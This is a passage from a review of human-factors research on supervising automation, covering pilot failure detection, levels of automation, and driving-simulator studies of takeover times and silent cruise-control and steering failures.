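### Pilots who missed failures on the axis they were flying

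Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, reached the opposite conclusion with more experienced people and a more realistic task. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings with no visibility. They flew the whole approach by hand, left it all to the autopilot, or controlled either the sideways path or the descent while the autopilot controlled the other. Some approaches had gusty winds, and some included a failure that affected either the sideways path or the descent.

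The pilots detected failures significantly faster on an axis the autopilot was flying than on one they were flying by hand. According to Gawron, all the failures they missed were on axes they were flying by hand.

Ephrath and Curry found that who was in control affected detection more than workload did. The two effects had to be separated because the pilots' workload was highest when they were flying and lowest when they were monitoring, and flying in gusts is hard work that leaves little attention for anything else.

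The type of failure may explain more. In Kessel and Wickens's task, the controls began to respond differently. In the landing studies, as Wickens and Kessel point out, the failure was a deviation added to the flight path. A pilot flying by hand in gusts corrects deviations all the time and could easily mistake another one for an effect of the wind. An aircraft on autopilot normally stays on its path, so a deviation is easier to notice. The autopilot in these studies also didn't adapt to the failure, so the deviation stayed visible.

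### Cues and spare capacity

To reconcile these results, the engineer William Rouse suggested in a 1981 review that controlling helps people detect failures if it provides cues that directly reveal them and the workload is low enough for people to use those cues. Otherwise, he suggested, controlling only takes attention away from looking for failures. Gawron finds this an "eminently plausible" explanation for why the joystick and landing studies disagreed.

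Of the two explanations Rouse proposed for the disagreement, the cues that each task provides seem to account for more of it than workload does. If workload were the main reason, giving Kessel and Wickens's controllers a second task should have eliminated or reversed their advantage. The second task reduced their performance, but they kept their advantage. Ephrath and Curry's analysis also suggests that workload wasn't the main reason.

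Workload matters, but its effect depends on what the extra task involves. In a 1980 experiment that Gawron reviews, Wickens and Kessel gave people either mental arithmetic or a second tracking task. Arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting failures, but the second tracking task did not. Controllers suffered more from the tracking task. Wickens and Kessel concluded that automation may shift the demands on a person without reducing them. By this reasoning, a supervising driver who is working out a household budget may be at more risk than one fiddling with a bottle top.

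For *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) put 20 licensed pilots, nearly all of them airline captains or first officers, in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot met two problems, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. In one, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice built up and slowly pushed the nose upwards. The pilots believed they were judging how realistic the simulator was, and flights with other problems or none made the two test problems harder to anticipate.

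| Problem | Average detection time, autopilot | Average detection time, manual | Most common first cue, autopilot | Most common first cue, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 20.4 s | 20.8 s | Engine pressure gauge | Aircraft rolling and turning |
| Icing | 77.7 s | 69.8 s | Control column moving | Nose rising, needing repeated correction |

Pilots detected the engine failure equally well by hand and on autopilot. Those flying by hand felt the aircraft pull to one side, while those on autopilot had time to look at the gauges. No gauge showed the ice, and pilots flying by hand detected it about eight seconds sooner, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Eight of the 20 pilots on autopilot noticed the ice only as the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two had apparently corrected for the ice without realising it, which may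 also explain why some of Ephrath and Curry's pilots missed failures on the axis they were flying.

The control column in this simulator moved when the autopilot moved the aircraft's controls, as it does in most current aircraft. Only two of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column during the icing flight on autopilot failed to notice the problem before the stall, compared with six of the seven who did not. The pilots with their hands on the column detected the ice 23 seconds earlier on average. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held on may have been more careful anyway. Still, the result suggests that someone who only feels what the automation is doing gets part of the advantage of controlling. A driver whose hands rest on a moving steering wheel is in a similar position.

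Feeling the aircraft move may matter less. In the first experiment of *Experiments and a model of pilot system failure detection*, a study of simulated lunar landings, fourteen pilots detected failures no faster when the simulator moved than when it stood still, even for failures that should have changed the motion. Their detection times depended on the type of failure and on how many axes they were flying by hand.

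### Watching engine gauges while doing other work

In the joystick experiments, people who monitored the autopilot had little else to do in a third of their trials. Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues, by contrast, had participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand. The participants also had to either watch the engine instruments for malfunctions themselves or check an automated system that did so.

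Gawron reports that people detected 70% of the engine malfunctions when they were responsible for the task, and less than 40% when the automation was. Pilots who supervised the automation detected less than 60%. The more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its failures people caught.

This comparison differs from the joystick experiment's because nobody controlled the engine in either condition. People watched the same gauges for the same malfunctions, and only the responsibility for catching them changed. A weaker mental model of how the engine responds to inputs therefore can't explain the drop from 70% to below 40%. People with two other tasks probably looked less often at gauges that a machine was already checking.

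Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had reported stronger evidence for this in 1993. Forty people worked with automation whose reliability either stayed constant or changed every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse at detecting automation failures. In a second experiment, participants had only the engine task, and the problem did not appear. So people can monitor automation effectively for a while when they have nothing else to do. This is encouraging for a driver who gives the road full attention, but 30-minute sessions with frequent malfunctions are weak evidence about a quiet three-hour drive.

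### Who makes the decision

Endsley and Esin Kiris, in an experiment published in 1995, asked whether people recover better if they keep part of a decision for themselves. The task was to make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to choose among options. They compared five levels of control:

1. The person decided without help.
2. The system recommended an option and the person decided.
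3. The system chose, but needed the person's consent to act.
4. The system acted unless the person vetoed it.
5. The system decided and acted alone.

When the expert system failed, everyone had to decide unaided. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness than people who had been deciding for themselves all along. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where the person still had a part in the decision. People under full automation had still perceived the relevant information, but they understood less of what it meant.

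Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing of information. This is close to the mental-model account. Understanding fell but perception didn't, which supports that account better than simple inattention, which should have reduced both. However, the evidence is about how quickly people made decisions, so it doesn't show whether passive people take longer to notice that a system has gone wrong. It also doesn't show that low situation awareness caused the slow decisions, only that the two occurred together.

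In another experiment from Gawron's review, J. H. Kerstholt and P. O. Passenier gave 30 maritime students a system that helped them diagnose faults on a ship. In one version, the students had to enter readings from the affected equipment before they received a diagnosis. In the other, the system did everything. Both versions gave the same advice, but students with the fully automated version took more incorrect actions. After the researchers removed the support, students who had entered readings diagnosed faults in a more structured way. Entering the readings made them do part of the reasoning, and they seem to have retained some of it.

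Keeping people involved does not always raise their situation awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a later experiment, with 30 people, that separated choosing an action from carrying it out. Automating the carrying out improved performance while everything worked but slowed people's recovery after a failure. Automating the choice was associated with higher situation awareness, the reverse of what the 1995 experiment would suggest. In this experiment, recovery depended on whether people had been carrying out the actions themselves. If awareness and recovery can vary separately like this, a loss of awareness is not enough to explain why people recover badly.

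### The lumberjack claim

Wickens generalised from results like these to the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps people until it fails. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) applies Endsley's similar "automation conundrum" to cars as well as aircraft.

The claim matters to designers because automation can save time on average and still be dangerous when it fails. Suppose that automation saves a minute on each routine task but adds 20 minutes when it fails. If it fails once in 100 tasks, a user gains 99 minutes and loses 20. In a power plant or a car, though, a slow response to failure can cause an explosion or a death.

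The main evidence is the meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. They compared conditions with more and less automation within the experiments and found that people performed worse after a failure when more had been automated. The results also suggested that the risk depends on what the system does. Systems that gather or interpret information caused relatively little trouble when they failed, but losses became more likely when a system also selected an action. In a car, a display that highlights a slower vehicle ahead is therefore in the lower-risk group. Adaptive cruise control, which selects and carries out braking, is in the higher-risk group, as is every partial automation system.

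Researchers disagree about how to rank systems as more or less automated. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a debate set off by David Kaber, who has studied levels of automation since the 1990s. In Kaber's version of conditional automation, the human would monitor and intervene more than in SAE's Level 3. The ranking affects predictions about cars. A Level 3 system does more of the driving than a Level 2 system, so by the lumberjack claim its driver should respond worse to the same failure. But the Level 3 driver is also supposed to get a warning and some time to respond, so the failures are often not the same.

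Most of the 18 experiments used students and fairly simple simulations, but Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the effect among professional nuclear operators. If the effect occurs in students who have just learned a task but not in people with years of experience, we may learn little from it about skilled work.

The failed valve that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected to is like a burst tyre in a car whose driving system is working normally. A driver's response to the tyre would be worth studying, but it wouldn't show what happens when the driving system fails.

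Their objection to the number of crews also matters because the study's main result is that it found no effect. Suppose automation slows operators by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by convention. An experiment that tests ten crews with and without automation would find a statistically significant difference only about 29% of the time. Finding one 80% of the time would take 34 professional control room crews, which few laboratories can recruit. A small study that finds no effect is therefore only weak evidence that automation does not slow operators.

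The meta-analysis therefore still supports a general tendency, mostly among people with limited experience of the task. It doesn't show how large the tendency is for professionals or for drivers. Drivers fall somewhere between novices and professionals because most are highly practised at driving but have had no training in supervising a machine that drives.

### From joysticks and cockpits to cars

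The laboratory failures most like the stopped car on the motorway are those in which the automation stops working. Gawron describes a 1968 study by Donald Vreuls and colleagues of autopilot failures during simulated landing approaches. Pilots missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot slowly steered the aircraft off course, but 39 of 216 (18%) in which it went dead. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect a dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to detect one that was drifting. When an autopilot goes dead, the pilot sees no sign of it until the aircraft moves off its path. Similarly, when a car fails to brake, the only sign the driver sees is the obstacle getting closer.

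The time available also differs. Kessel and Wickens counted a detection if it came within six seconds, and in their pretests most responses came at around three seconds. The driver in the motorway example has 2.1 seconds for everything that must happen before hard braking begins. These times are not directly comparable, because a stationary car is easier to recognise than a subtle change in a cursor's response. Even so, a detection that counted as a success in the laboratory could come too late on the road.

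People in the joystick experiment expected a failure every 30 seconds, so they had no reason to trust the automation and little chance to become bored. Trust and boredom therefore can't explain the result, which makes the experiment a cleaner test of what people learn from controlling. But with failures this frequent, the experiment can't show how much a weak mental model matters to a driver who has gone a year without one. For that driver, inattention and misplaced trust may do much more harm than a weak mental model.

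Drivers' years of manual practice may protect them only partly, because the students who controlled first and then monitored still did worse than people who were controlling at the time. The experiment followed participants for only three days after they stopped controlling, so it doesn't show whether that protection would last through months of mostly automated driving.

Another problem is that manual and supervising drivers have different tasks. In the joystick experiment, controllers and monitors had to detect the same fault, a change in how the cursor responded. On the motorway, a manual driver only has to see the stopped car and brake, but a supervising driver also has to work out that the automation isn't braking. This extra step could make the supervising driver respond later, even with an equally good mental model of the car and the road. An experiment that gives both drivers the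 same hazard measures the full effect of supervision, including the extra step. To isolate the effect of a poor mental model, it would also have to vary what the supervising drivers know about the automation.

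## Simulator studies of takeover after a warning

Most driving-simulator experiments on takeover put every participant in an automated car, give a warning and time the response. Unlike the joystick experiments, they don't compare people who supervise with people who drive. The results are good evidence of how quickly people resume driving after a warning, but weaker evidence about mental models.

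### The standard experiment

A typical experiment consists of a period of automated driving, a side task, a takeover request, a hazard and a measured response. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent example with 38 drivers. During the automated drive, participants had no side task, held a conversation or did an auditory memory task. At a set point, they heard a spoken request to take control. The hazard was either a pedestrian who had walked into the road or a crashed car blocking the left lane. Each driver completed all six combinations of task and hazard.

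The length of the manoeuvre depended much more on the hazard than on the side task. With no side task, drivers needed about 15 seconds from their first input to get clear of the pedestrian, but less than nine to get past the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed these times significantly. The times exclude takeover time, which ends at the driver's first input.

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* (2017), used a more informative design, because one group drove by hand. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 on a simulated German motorway, where the automation drove at 120 km/h. A second group monitored the automation, a third read articles on a tablet, and a fourth played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to stop playing. All four groups faced the same kinds of situations, and the manual drivers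 heard a warning when the others received a takeover request.

The automation in this experiment recognised all its limits and never raised a false alarm, and the researchers told participants so. It would also brake hard by itself before hitting a vehicle ahead. Participants therefore had no reason to watch for failures. Each drive lasted only about five minutes, so the experiment also can't show how a long, uneventful journey affects a driver.

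### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they could finish what they were doing before taking over. In another experiment, which was close to a reaction-time test, people had to brake for a bright red stop sign and did so in 0.87 seconds.

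The distribution is right-skewed, so a few very long times raise the average. Individual drivers' times within an experiment are skewed in the same way. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median. A group with a mean of 2.72 seconds would therefore have a median of about 2.4 seconds. Times also varied more in groups with longer averages.

The average takeover time is probably shorter than drivers would need on their first takeover. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the times come from drivers who had already taken over at least once. The average also excludes drivers who never responded, because they have no takeover time. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may be less inclined to hurry in a simulator because nobody can get hurt.

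### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each condition mainly by comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment and by fitting a statistical model to all 520 average takeover times. The model's baseline is an urgent takeover from conditional automation, with a warning sound and a visual side task. The driver isn't holding a device and doesn't have to take other traffic into account. The model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for this baseline.

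| Condition | Average difference within experiments | Model estimate (baseline 2.15 s) |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower | 3.43 s if urgency is low |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower | 2.71 s |
| Other traffic to consider | 0.49 s slower | 2.58 s |
| Visual side task, hands free | 0.29 s slower | 1.95 s without the task |
| Warning with sound | 1.41 s faster than a visual-only warning | 2.66 s without sound |
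| Warning with vibration | 1.41 s faster than a visual-only warning | 1.80 s with vibration added |
| Second takeover in the experiment | 1.00 s faster | Not in the model |
| Request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster | Not in the model |

The model multiplies effects instead of adding them. Holding a device makes a takeover 1.26 times as long, and low urgency makes it 1.59 times as long, so for a driver in both conditions:

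takeover time = 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59 ≈ 4.3 seconds

The device therefore adds about 0.6 seconds to an urgent takeover and 0.9 seconds to a relaxed one. This may partly explain why the two columns differ.

The within-experiment figures for traffic, sound, vibration and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies. For sound, the model's estimate is only about a third as large as the within-experiment figure. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An experiment for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, also found that the most effective takeover requests had a non-visual component. A driver who is reading can easily miss a symbol on the dashboard.

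Handheld devices slow takeover mainly because drivers have to put them down and move their arms back to the controls. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, this arm movement took longer than perceiving and processing the warning. In a later meta-analysis limited to Level 3, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance*, Shi and Bengler (2022) found slower takeovers after activities that occupied the hands or blocked the view of the road. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks that involved looking and thinking lengthened takeover time, and that tasks that also involved handling something lengthened it more.

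These reviews probably draw on many of the same experiments, so they aren't three independent confirmations. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it fits the small effects of conversation and memory that Azimi and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable effect of listening or mental load on takeover time. Much of the delay after a side task seems to come from drivers having their hands full and their eyes off the road, so a theory of mental models isn't needed to explain it.

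Age made no consistent difference to takeover time, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, so this is surprising if takeover time measures how fast a person can respond. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time largely measures how fast a person chooses to respond, and that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't need to.

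### Drivers use the time they are given

The effect of the time budget supports that interpretation. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 studies and gave the average takeover time at the four most common time budgets. The last column of the table shows the difference between the time budget and the average takeover time.

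| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers given seven seconds' warning instead of three used nearly half of the extra four seconds before responding and kept the rest as a safety margin. The three-second warning looks best if judged only by takeover time, but it leaves drivers less than two seconds to avoid the hazard.

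The figures in each row come from different experiments, so the time budget may not be the only cause of the differences. Liang and colleagues list several experiments that varied the budget directly. In one, average takeover time rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds when drivers had seven seconds instead of five. In another, it rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with 11, then fell slightly with 15. Two experiments that compared budgets of around four and seven seconds found almost no change. Drivers generally take longer to take over when they have more time, but not always.

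Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala drew for ordinary braking, between drivers' ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before taking the wheel. In Eriksson and Stanton's own experiment, 26 drivers resumed control when nothing was urgent. They took much longer than drivers in the urgent experiments, and longer still if they had a side task.

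A short takeover time can be a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered violently.

### Hands return before understanding

Kuehn and colleagues timed several steps of the takeover separately. After a heavily distracting side task, 90% of drivers had done each of the following by these times:

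| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Some drivers apparently drove for several seconds before checking their speed or looking for traffic behind them. A glance at the mirror is only a rough sign of understanding, because a driver who brakes and stays in lane may not need one. But a driver who swerves into the next lane to avoid a crash may cause another if they don't look first.

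The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a simulator study at University College London and Loughborough University in which 97 people watched films, played Tetris, read magazines, did puzzles, drank water or mimed eating popcorn with cotton balls. After two to four minutes, the car asked them to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so". Average takeover times were mostly between three and five seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds.

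At UCL, only about 12% of drivers playing Tetris on a handheld phone stopped the game and put the phone away. More than 90% of magazine readers put the magazine away. Some people drove with a film or game still running. Across the study, drivers rarely checked their mirrors. In one scenario the car approached roadworks with a lower speed limit, and in the other a traffic jam cleared. About 17% of drivers at UCL and 10% at Loughborough didn't reach the appropriate speed for the situation within 30 seconds. They had resumed control but may not have understood the reason for the takeover request.

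At Loughborough, 83% of drivers put the handheld phone away. Drivers there had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to give them control, whereas drivers at UCL took over by using the wheel or pedals. Having to say they were ready may have prompted people to finish with the phone first. The Loughborough analysis included only 24 people, and other differences between the sites could also explain the gap, but the result is a reason to test handover procedures that take slightly longer.

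Other experiments also found that drivers can be physically ready to take over before they are fully aware of the situation. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) cites work by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf in which drivers grabbed the wheel quickly while their situation awareness was still impaired. According to the Department for Transport's review of the same work, side tasks didn't significantly delay drivers in returning their hands to the wheel, but drivers who had been reading or watching videos strayed further from the centre of the lane.

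### How long it takes to rebuild situation awareness

Lu measured how long it takes people to understand a traffic scene. In the first of three experiments, 34 people watched traffic clips lasting between one and 20 seconds. They then placed cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their knowledge of the number of cars improved with longer clips, levelling off between seven and 12 seconds. According to the Department for Transport's summary of this work, judging relative speeds took 20 seconds or more.

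In the second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed the car ahead slowing to a stop. They had to decide whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or leave the automation in control. After nine seconds of viewing, they chose correctly in only 75% of the hazardous scenes. When they had only one second to view the scene, the hazard made them less aware of the rest of the traffic because it kept them from looking in the rear-view mirror.

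These times probably overstate what a driver needs to brake, since a driver can stop behind one car without knowing where all the others are. They may be closer to what a safe lane change on a busy road requires. The clips also left out parts of a real takeover, such as putting down a phone and controlling the car. The Department for Transport's review found estimates ranging from 3 to 20 seconds. This range is unsurprising, since some of the studies timed a physical response and others tested people's knowledge of the whole scene.

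Lu's third experiment tested a two-stage warning with 41 drivers approaching zebra crossings in a simulator. In one condition, 12 seconds before the crossing, the car asked drivers to start watching the road. If pedestrians then crossed, it issued a takeover request five seconds before a collision. In the other condition, drivers received only the takeover request. With both warnings, drivers looked at the road when asked, performed better in the takeover, and reported less workload and more trust. The early warning gave them time to build up a picture of the traffic and told them that they might soon have to act, but the experiment doesn't separate these two benefits.

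### What improves the quality of a takeover

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments that measured takeover timing, quality or both. Side tasks made takeovers worse, especially when they made the same kinds of demand as driving, as when looking at a screen competes with looking at the road.

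They found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets impair performance. Very short budgets must impair it, because a driver with one second at motorway speed has no good options. Researchers may mainly have compared budgets long enough for most participants to cope. Results on takeover quality are also hard to combine across studies. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators of takeover outcomes, some of which conflict. For example, hard braking can preserve a larger gap to the obstacle but be less comfortable for the driver.

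Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no effect in Weaver and DeLucia's analysis. By contrast, air traffic controllers in an experiment described earlier coped better with a failure when they had an additional display. But the drivers had only seconds to read the information and needed to look at the road, so the result doesn't show that information is useless if drivers learn it beforehand.

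### How much warning is enough

This example is an illustration. A car travelling at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) approaches a stationary obstacle, and the automation issues a takeover request but does not slow down. The driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. The shortest warning that avoids a collision is:

minimum warning = takeover time + speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

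The second term is 31.3 ÷ 14, or about 2.2 seconds. The calculation uses Zhang and colleagues' 2.72 seconds for the average driver and eight seconds for a slow one. Eight seconds is the upper end of the range within which 90% of Kuehn and colleagues' heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automation.

| | Average driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.72 s | 8 s |
| Distance covered before braking | 85 m | 250 m |
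| Braking distance | 70 m | 70 m |
| Total distance | 155 m | 320 m |
| Minimum warning | 5.0 s | 10.2 s |

A five-second warning is the minimum for an average driver, who would stop right at the obstacle. A slow driver given the same warning would reach it at 70 mph without braking. Even a 10.2-second warning would be too short for the slowest tenth of the heavily distracted drivers.

Eight seconds is a cautious estimate for an emergency. The drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' study knew that the automation would stay on until they switched it off, so they could take their time, and many would probably respond faster to an obstacle straight ahead. But the calculation also assumes that the driver immediately brakes hard and doesn't need to look around first.

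Researchers usually recommend more time than the bare minimum. Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into the takeover time and a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. In ten of the experiments they list, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the recommended buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, making an average budget of about 8.7 seconds. Individual recommendations ranged from five to 15 seconds. In one experiment that tested buffers of three to six seconds, drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions within the limit the researchers had set. The average driver in the example above has a buffer of only 2.2 seconds.

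Very long warnings may also cause problems. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline, partly because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. They base this hypothesis on a qualitative reading of the literature and call for experiments to measure the curve.

United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems give the driver at least ten seconds to respond after a takeover request, according to the Department for Transport. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a safe stop. The first system approved under these rules in the UK works only up to 60 km/h. At that speed the slow driver would need about 9.2 seconds, so ten seconds would be just enough. The automatic stop protects drivers who take longer, but a Level 2 car may provide neither the warning nor the stop.

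### What a second takeover reveals about mental models

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about a second faster the second time they had to do it in an experiment, one of the largest effects they found. The mental-model account can explain this, because after one takeover a driver has learned what kind of situation the automation can't handle and what the car does when it hands back control.

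Expectancy can also explain it. Once a takeover has happened, the driver knows that another could come at any time and recognises the sound. Drivers who could predict a request from its timing, the traffic or the weather were about half a second faster than those who couldn't. Subtracting this from the full second would not reliably isolate the effect of a better mental model, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments and the estimate for anticipation rests on very few. Drivers may also have become quicker at finding the controls.

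An experiment could separate these explanations by varying drivers' first experience. Some drivers would have to take over because of missing lane markings, others because of an obstacle, and a third group would only hear that a request was likely. All would then meet an obstacle. If drivers improve because they have a better mental model of the automation's limits, those who had already met an obstacle should do best. If expecting a request is enough, all three groups should do about equally well.

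Comparisons between levels of automation suggest that watching the road helps drivers take over faster. In Zhang and colleagues' model, with urgency and side tasks held constant, drivers took over in 1.62 seconds with partial automation (Level 2) and 2.15 seconds with conditional automation (Level 3). However, only 62 of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis came from Level 2, and it excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel, as many Level 2 cars do. Reviews also do not always separate the levels. Shi and Bengler infer that *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) also pooled Level 2 with higher levels.

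In Kuehn and colleagues' experiment, people who monitored the automation responded later than people driving by hand, although both groups heard a warning at the same point and neither had a side task. The mental-model account predicts this result. But the manual drivers already had control of the car, and the monitoring group had been told not to take over until they received a takeover request. Some of the delay must come from physically taking control, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

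Sleepiness could add to the delay on longer drives. The Department for Transport's review describes an experiment in which 27% of people supervising an automated car showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6% of those watching videos or reading. In another experiment, people who had been playing games took over faster than people who had been monitoring. Both results suggest that a supervisor can respond slowly for reasons unrelated to knowledge of the system, though neither shows that playing games is safe in a Level 2 car.

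A takeover request also makes an accurate mental model less necessary. The driver doesn't have to predict whether the car will brake, because the request is a signal to take over. Someone who wrongly believes that the automation can handle a stopped vehicle could still do well in most of these experiments.

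## Simulator studies of failures without a warning

Silent failures are the proper test of supervised driving because the driver has to detect the failure as well as respond to it. The driver's only evidence is how the car moves, and at first a car that has stopped following a bend looks much like one that is taking it slightly wide.

Simulators let researchers safely test dangerous failures, such as a car heading for a motorcyclist, and repeat them exactly. But participants often know the automation will fail, sometimes within the next minute, so these experiments mostly show how well people respond when they are prepared.

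### Steering failures in bends

In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, an automated car drove round a bend at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph) on a road three metres wide. Partway through each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift towards one edge. Participants rested their hands loosely on the wheel, which moved with the car, and pulled a paddle to take over. The 20 participants were staff and students aged 20 to 32, and each completed 192 trials.

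The failures differed in how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened. Four severities were repeated, ranging from the most severe, in which the car went straight on and would have left the road after 2.23 seconds, to the least severe, in which it would have taken 9.55 seconds. Another 24 failures, with varied starting times and directions, made the pattern harder to learn.

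Mole and colleagues summarised drivers' responses with a statistical model. Without a side task, the average safety margin was:

time to lane crossing at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time to lane crossing at failure

The model gives these averages for the four repeated failures:

| Time to lane crossing at failure | Driver's response time | Time to lane crossing at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
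| 4.68 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.12 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.55 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Drivers took longer to respond to gentle failures but still had more time left before the car reached the edge. If they had reacted after a fixed 1.1 seconds, they would have had about 8.5 seconds left in the gentlest failure. If they had waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge, the last column would be the same in every row. Their actual responses fell between these two patterns.

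The car left the road in only nine trials (0.25%), each time after the driver had taken over. But the drivers had nothing to look at except the road, and every trial included a failure.

### Mental load and predicted lane departures

In half of the trials, participants also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a thumb button when they heard certain ones, and kept count. They could do this without looking away or moving their hands. The task reduced the average margin at takeover by about 0.1 seconds and made responses roughly 10% more variable. Drivers also turned the wheel about 12% less than they would have without the task at the same margin.

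These effects are small, and Zhang and colleagues found no reliable effect of listening tasks on takeover time after a warning. But a small change in the average can matter a lot for the slowest responses. Mole and colleagues used their model to simulate new drivers, and counted a lane departure whenever the driver took over with less than half a second to spare. For a failure that would carry the car out of its lane in two seconds, they predicted a departure in 1.3% of cases without the memory task and 4.4% with it. For gentler failures, which would take more than four seconds to do so, they predicted about 0.5% and 1.5%.

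Two seconds is a realistic figure for a fast road. If a car in the middle of its lane stops turning in a bend and goes straight on, its centre reaches the lane edge after approximately:

time to lane crossing = √(bend radius × lane width) ÷ speed

On a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres and a lane 3.65 metres wide, a car at 60 mph has about 1.6 seconds before its centre crosses the lane line. On a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres, a car at 70 mph has 2.7 seconds. The wheels would cross sooner, after about 1.1 seconds on the rural bend for a car 1.8 metres wide.

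Mole and colleagues call their predictions a lower bound because drivers in other experiments were about a second slower when they could not predict a takeover. Adding one second to the response times in their model would produce lane departures in more than 75% of failures on these two bends. That figure is rough, because it applies a delay measured after warnings to failures without them, and because the rural bend is sharper than any they tested. It still shows that a surprised driver would have little time to spare.

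Differences in how the same driver responded to different failures also accounted for about 61% of the variation in safety margins, while differences between drivers accounted for 35%. Keeping slow drivers from using these systems would therefore prevent only some of the late responses.

### A cruise control that does not brake

Silent braking failures are closer to the case of the stopped car on the motorway. In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) had 49 people follow a van at 100 km/h in a moving simulator. They drove first with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic, and then with adaptive cruise control, which normally kept them 2.5 seconds behind the van. The drivers steered throughout.

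The van braked six times in each drive. In the adaptive drive, the system handled four of these but did not respond to the third and sixth, so the car continued at 100 km/h. A barrier on the left discouraged drivers from swerving around the van.

Drivers braked significantly later when the adaptive system failed than when they were using ordinary cruise control. With either system, they braked sooner if the van slowed harder. They were also quicker at the second adaptive failure than the first, but did not improve with ordinary cruise control.

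This comparison of supervising and driving is better than most because both systems work the accelerator for the driver, so having a foot off the pedals can't by itself explain the delay. The main difference was that the adaptive system normally braked for the van and the other never did. Drivers always used the adaptive system second, after seeing the van brake six times, which probably makes the delay look smaller.

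Afterwards, the researchers asked what had first alerted drivers to the failure. Twenty-seven of the 49 said the car had not responded as they expected, for instance because they didn't feel it slow down. Another 12 had noticed the gap getting too small or closing too fast. Nine had not noticed a failure. They may have braked for the van without realizing that the system should have done so.

### How evidence of a failure builds up

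Both experiments fit the idea that drivers accumulate evidence until they have enough to act on. They reach that point sooner when what they see differs more from what they predicted. This would explain why the drivers in Mole and colleagues' study were slow to respond to a gentle drift.

When a car approaches an obstacle, the main visual evidence is looming, the growth of the obstacle's image on the retina. An obstacle of width W at distance d fills an angle of about W/d. If the car closes on it at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of:

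θ̇ ≈ Wv/d²

For a stopped car 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 31.3 metres per second (70 mph), the rate is very low at first:

| Distance | Rate of growth |
|---|---|
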